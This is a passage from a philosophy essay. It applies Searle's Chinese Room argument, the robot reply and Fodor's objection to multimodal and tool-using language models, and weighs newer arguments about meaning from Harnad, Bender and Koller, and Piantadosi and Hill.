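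Searle pointed out that the robot reply "tacitly concedes" his main point. If a program understands nothing in a closed room but does understand when it runs in a robot, then the program alone isn't enough, and the connection to the world makes the difference. Some supporters of the reply agree. The philosopher Tim Crane wrote in 1991 that the symbols might begin to have meaning if the outside world had some effect on the room, and that this "concedes that thinking cannot be simply symbol manipulation".

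But Searle also denied that the robot would understand. As in his answer to the combination reply, he imagined himself inside it, matching shapes without knowing that some come from a camera and others move its limbs. He concluded that the robot has no thoughts about anything and simply moves as a result of its wiring and program.

Fodor rejected this further conclusion. In 1980 he thought that the right causal connections to the world could give a computer beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that nobody yet knew which connections were right, but that the right ones did not pass through a little man in the robot's head. In his view, Searle had shown that one odd connection fails and wrongly inferred that every connection would.

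Fodor's objection is a good one. Searle asks whether the man knows where the symbols come from, but that matters only if their meaning depends on what he knows. The encyclopedia gives the example of a photograph of Turing, which is still of Turing even if someone looking at it takes him for somebody else. The robot's symbols might be about hamburgers in the same way, whatever the man thinks. But a photograph of Turing doesn't understand anything about Turing. Even if causes can make a symbol about something, Fodor still needs to explain how a machine with such symbols comes to understand them.

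Many language models now take images as well as text, which connects them to the world. A program turns each image into rows of numbers, so the man with the pencil would have more rows to multiply. This case is like Searle's robot, and both his answer and Fodor's objection apply.

Other models use tools. In the graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe systems made of a language model and a "harness", ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly and connects it to other software. If such a system deletes a file and then can't open it, it gets feedback from the world on its use of the word "delete". They note that this feedback reaches the model mostly as text, and changes its weights only if developers later use it for training. They know of no test of whether acting this way changes how a model represents what words mean.

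A harness is also a program, so a model with a harness is a bigger program, and Searle's conclusion applies to it as much as to the model alone. The files the system works with are not part of that program. If its connection to real files gives the system understanding, then Searle was wrong about robots but right that a program alone is not enough.

Human writing might connect a model to the world even if the model has no camera or tools. van Duijn and colleagues report an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) that people can refer to the mathematician Peano or the Andromeda galaxy without having perceived them, because they belong to a community that has long used those names. A model trained on that community's writing may be able to refer to them in a similar way.

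This argument is also compatible with Searle's narrow conclusion. If a random number generator happened to produce exactly the same weights as a trained model, the two would run the same program and give the same answers. But if words get their reference from the history of their use, only the trained model's words would refer to Andromeda, and that difference would not come from the program. The philosopher Fred Dretske held a view of this kind. He thought a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person, formed by a lightning strike in a swamp, would have no real beliefs because it would lack the right history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that his view would allow a machine to have beliefs if it acquired the right history by learning.

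Piantadosi and Hill (2022) defend language models in a way that does conflict with Searle. As van Duijn and colleagues summarise it, their argument is that concepts get their meaning largely from their connections to one another, which a program could supply. People don't perceive justice, prime numbers or quarks directly, and a model can learn from text alone how such concepts are related.

Some evidence suggests that models learn relations of this sort. Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that models trained only on text represent colour words in an arrangement that matches human colour perception. Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave the language model GPT-3 a few examples of direction words in a small grid world written out as text. GPT-3 then correctly used direction words that the examples had not covered, even when the researchers rotated the whole world, but not when they scrambled which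 word went with which direction.

Searle answered this sort of argument in 1990. Suppose the man in the room gets bored and decides that the Chinese symbols stand for moves in a chess game, while somebody looking through the window takes them for stock-market predictions. Searle thought people could interpret the symbols in unlimited ways, so nothing in the symbols themselves could make them mean one thing rather than another. The results on colours and directions make this less convincing, because a detailed structure that matches colour perception would make poor stock-market predictions. But matching something is not enough to mean it. A map that happened to match an unsurveyed coastline would not obviously be a map of that coastline, and it would certainly not understand it.

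### The argument in recent writing on language models

van Duijn and colleagues state Searle's conclusion accurately, as the claim that symbol manipulation is not sufficient for meaning. They also object to his choice of Chinese as the unintelligible language, since it has more than a billion native speakers. This is a criticism of the presentation, and the argument works with any language that the man doesn't know.

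Two other arguments have been presented as developments of Searle's, but both differ from it in important ways. Harnad compared a system whose symbols are defined only by other symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. He concluded that the symbols must connect to something outside language. In Bender and Koller's octopus test (2020), a clever octopus taps a cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the messages, and impersonates one of the islanders. This works for small talk but fails when the other islander asks for help with a bear. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the forms of language can't learn meaning, however large it becomes.

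Bender and Koller's octopus eventually gives itself away, while the man in Searle's room never does, so their argument includes a testable prediction about performance and his doesn't. They conclude that systems trained on text alone can't have learned meaning, which is stronger than Searle's conclusion that running a program doesn't guarantee it. Their conclusion is weaker in another respect, because it leaves room for systems with a connection to the world. The textbook's claim that tools supply the kind of link sceptics asked for is true of Harnad and of Bender and Koller, but not of Searle, who said in 1980 that adding such a link would make no difference.

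The textbook concludes that neither "stochastic parrot" (a system that strings words together by probability alone) nor "full understander" fits the evidence. It bases this partly on models' mistakes. GPT-4 decoded a simple code correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was improbable. Some models can define an ABAB rhyme scheme and then fail to write one. These results are good evidence of how reliably a model uses what it has learned, but they concern a different sort of understanding from Searle's, since he supposed that the man makes no mistakes.

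The current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, revised since Searle's death, leans the other way. It suggests that if models come to diagnose, argue and teach better than professionals do, insisting that they don't understand anything will look like sour grapes. It adds that if no test could ever distinguish "real" understanding from perfect use of language, real understanding would be undetectable and irrelevant. These arguments are a serious problem for the claim that such models understand nothing, but less of a problem for Searle's narrow conclusion, which allows that a fluent model might understand and says only that its program would not be enough to make it do so.

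The entry also reports that when asked in 2024 whether Searle's argument applied to it, ChatGPT answered yes, because it relies on statistical patterns and "lacks genuine comprehension". A few minutes earlier, it had answered that it understood English words. The later answer goes further than Searle's argument, since a system could rely on statistical patterns and also understand. Neither answer is evidence about whether ChatGPT understands, because the man in the room could hand out both in Chinese without understanding either.

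Bui and Choi stretch the argument further. Bui takes it to limit what neural networks can do, and Choi takes it to show that only biological neurons can understand.
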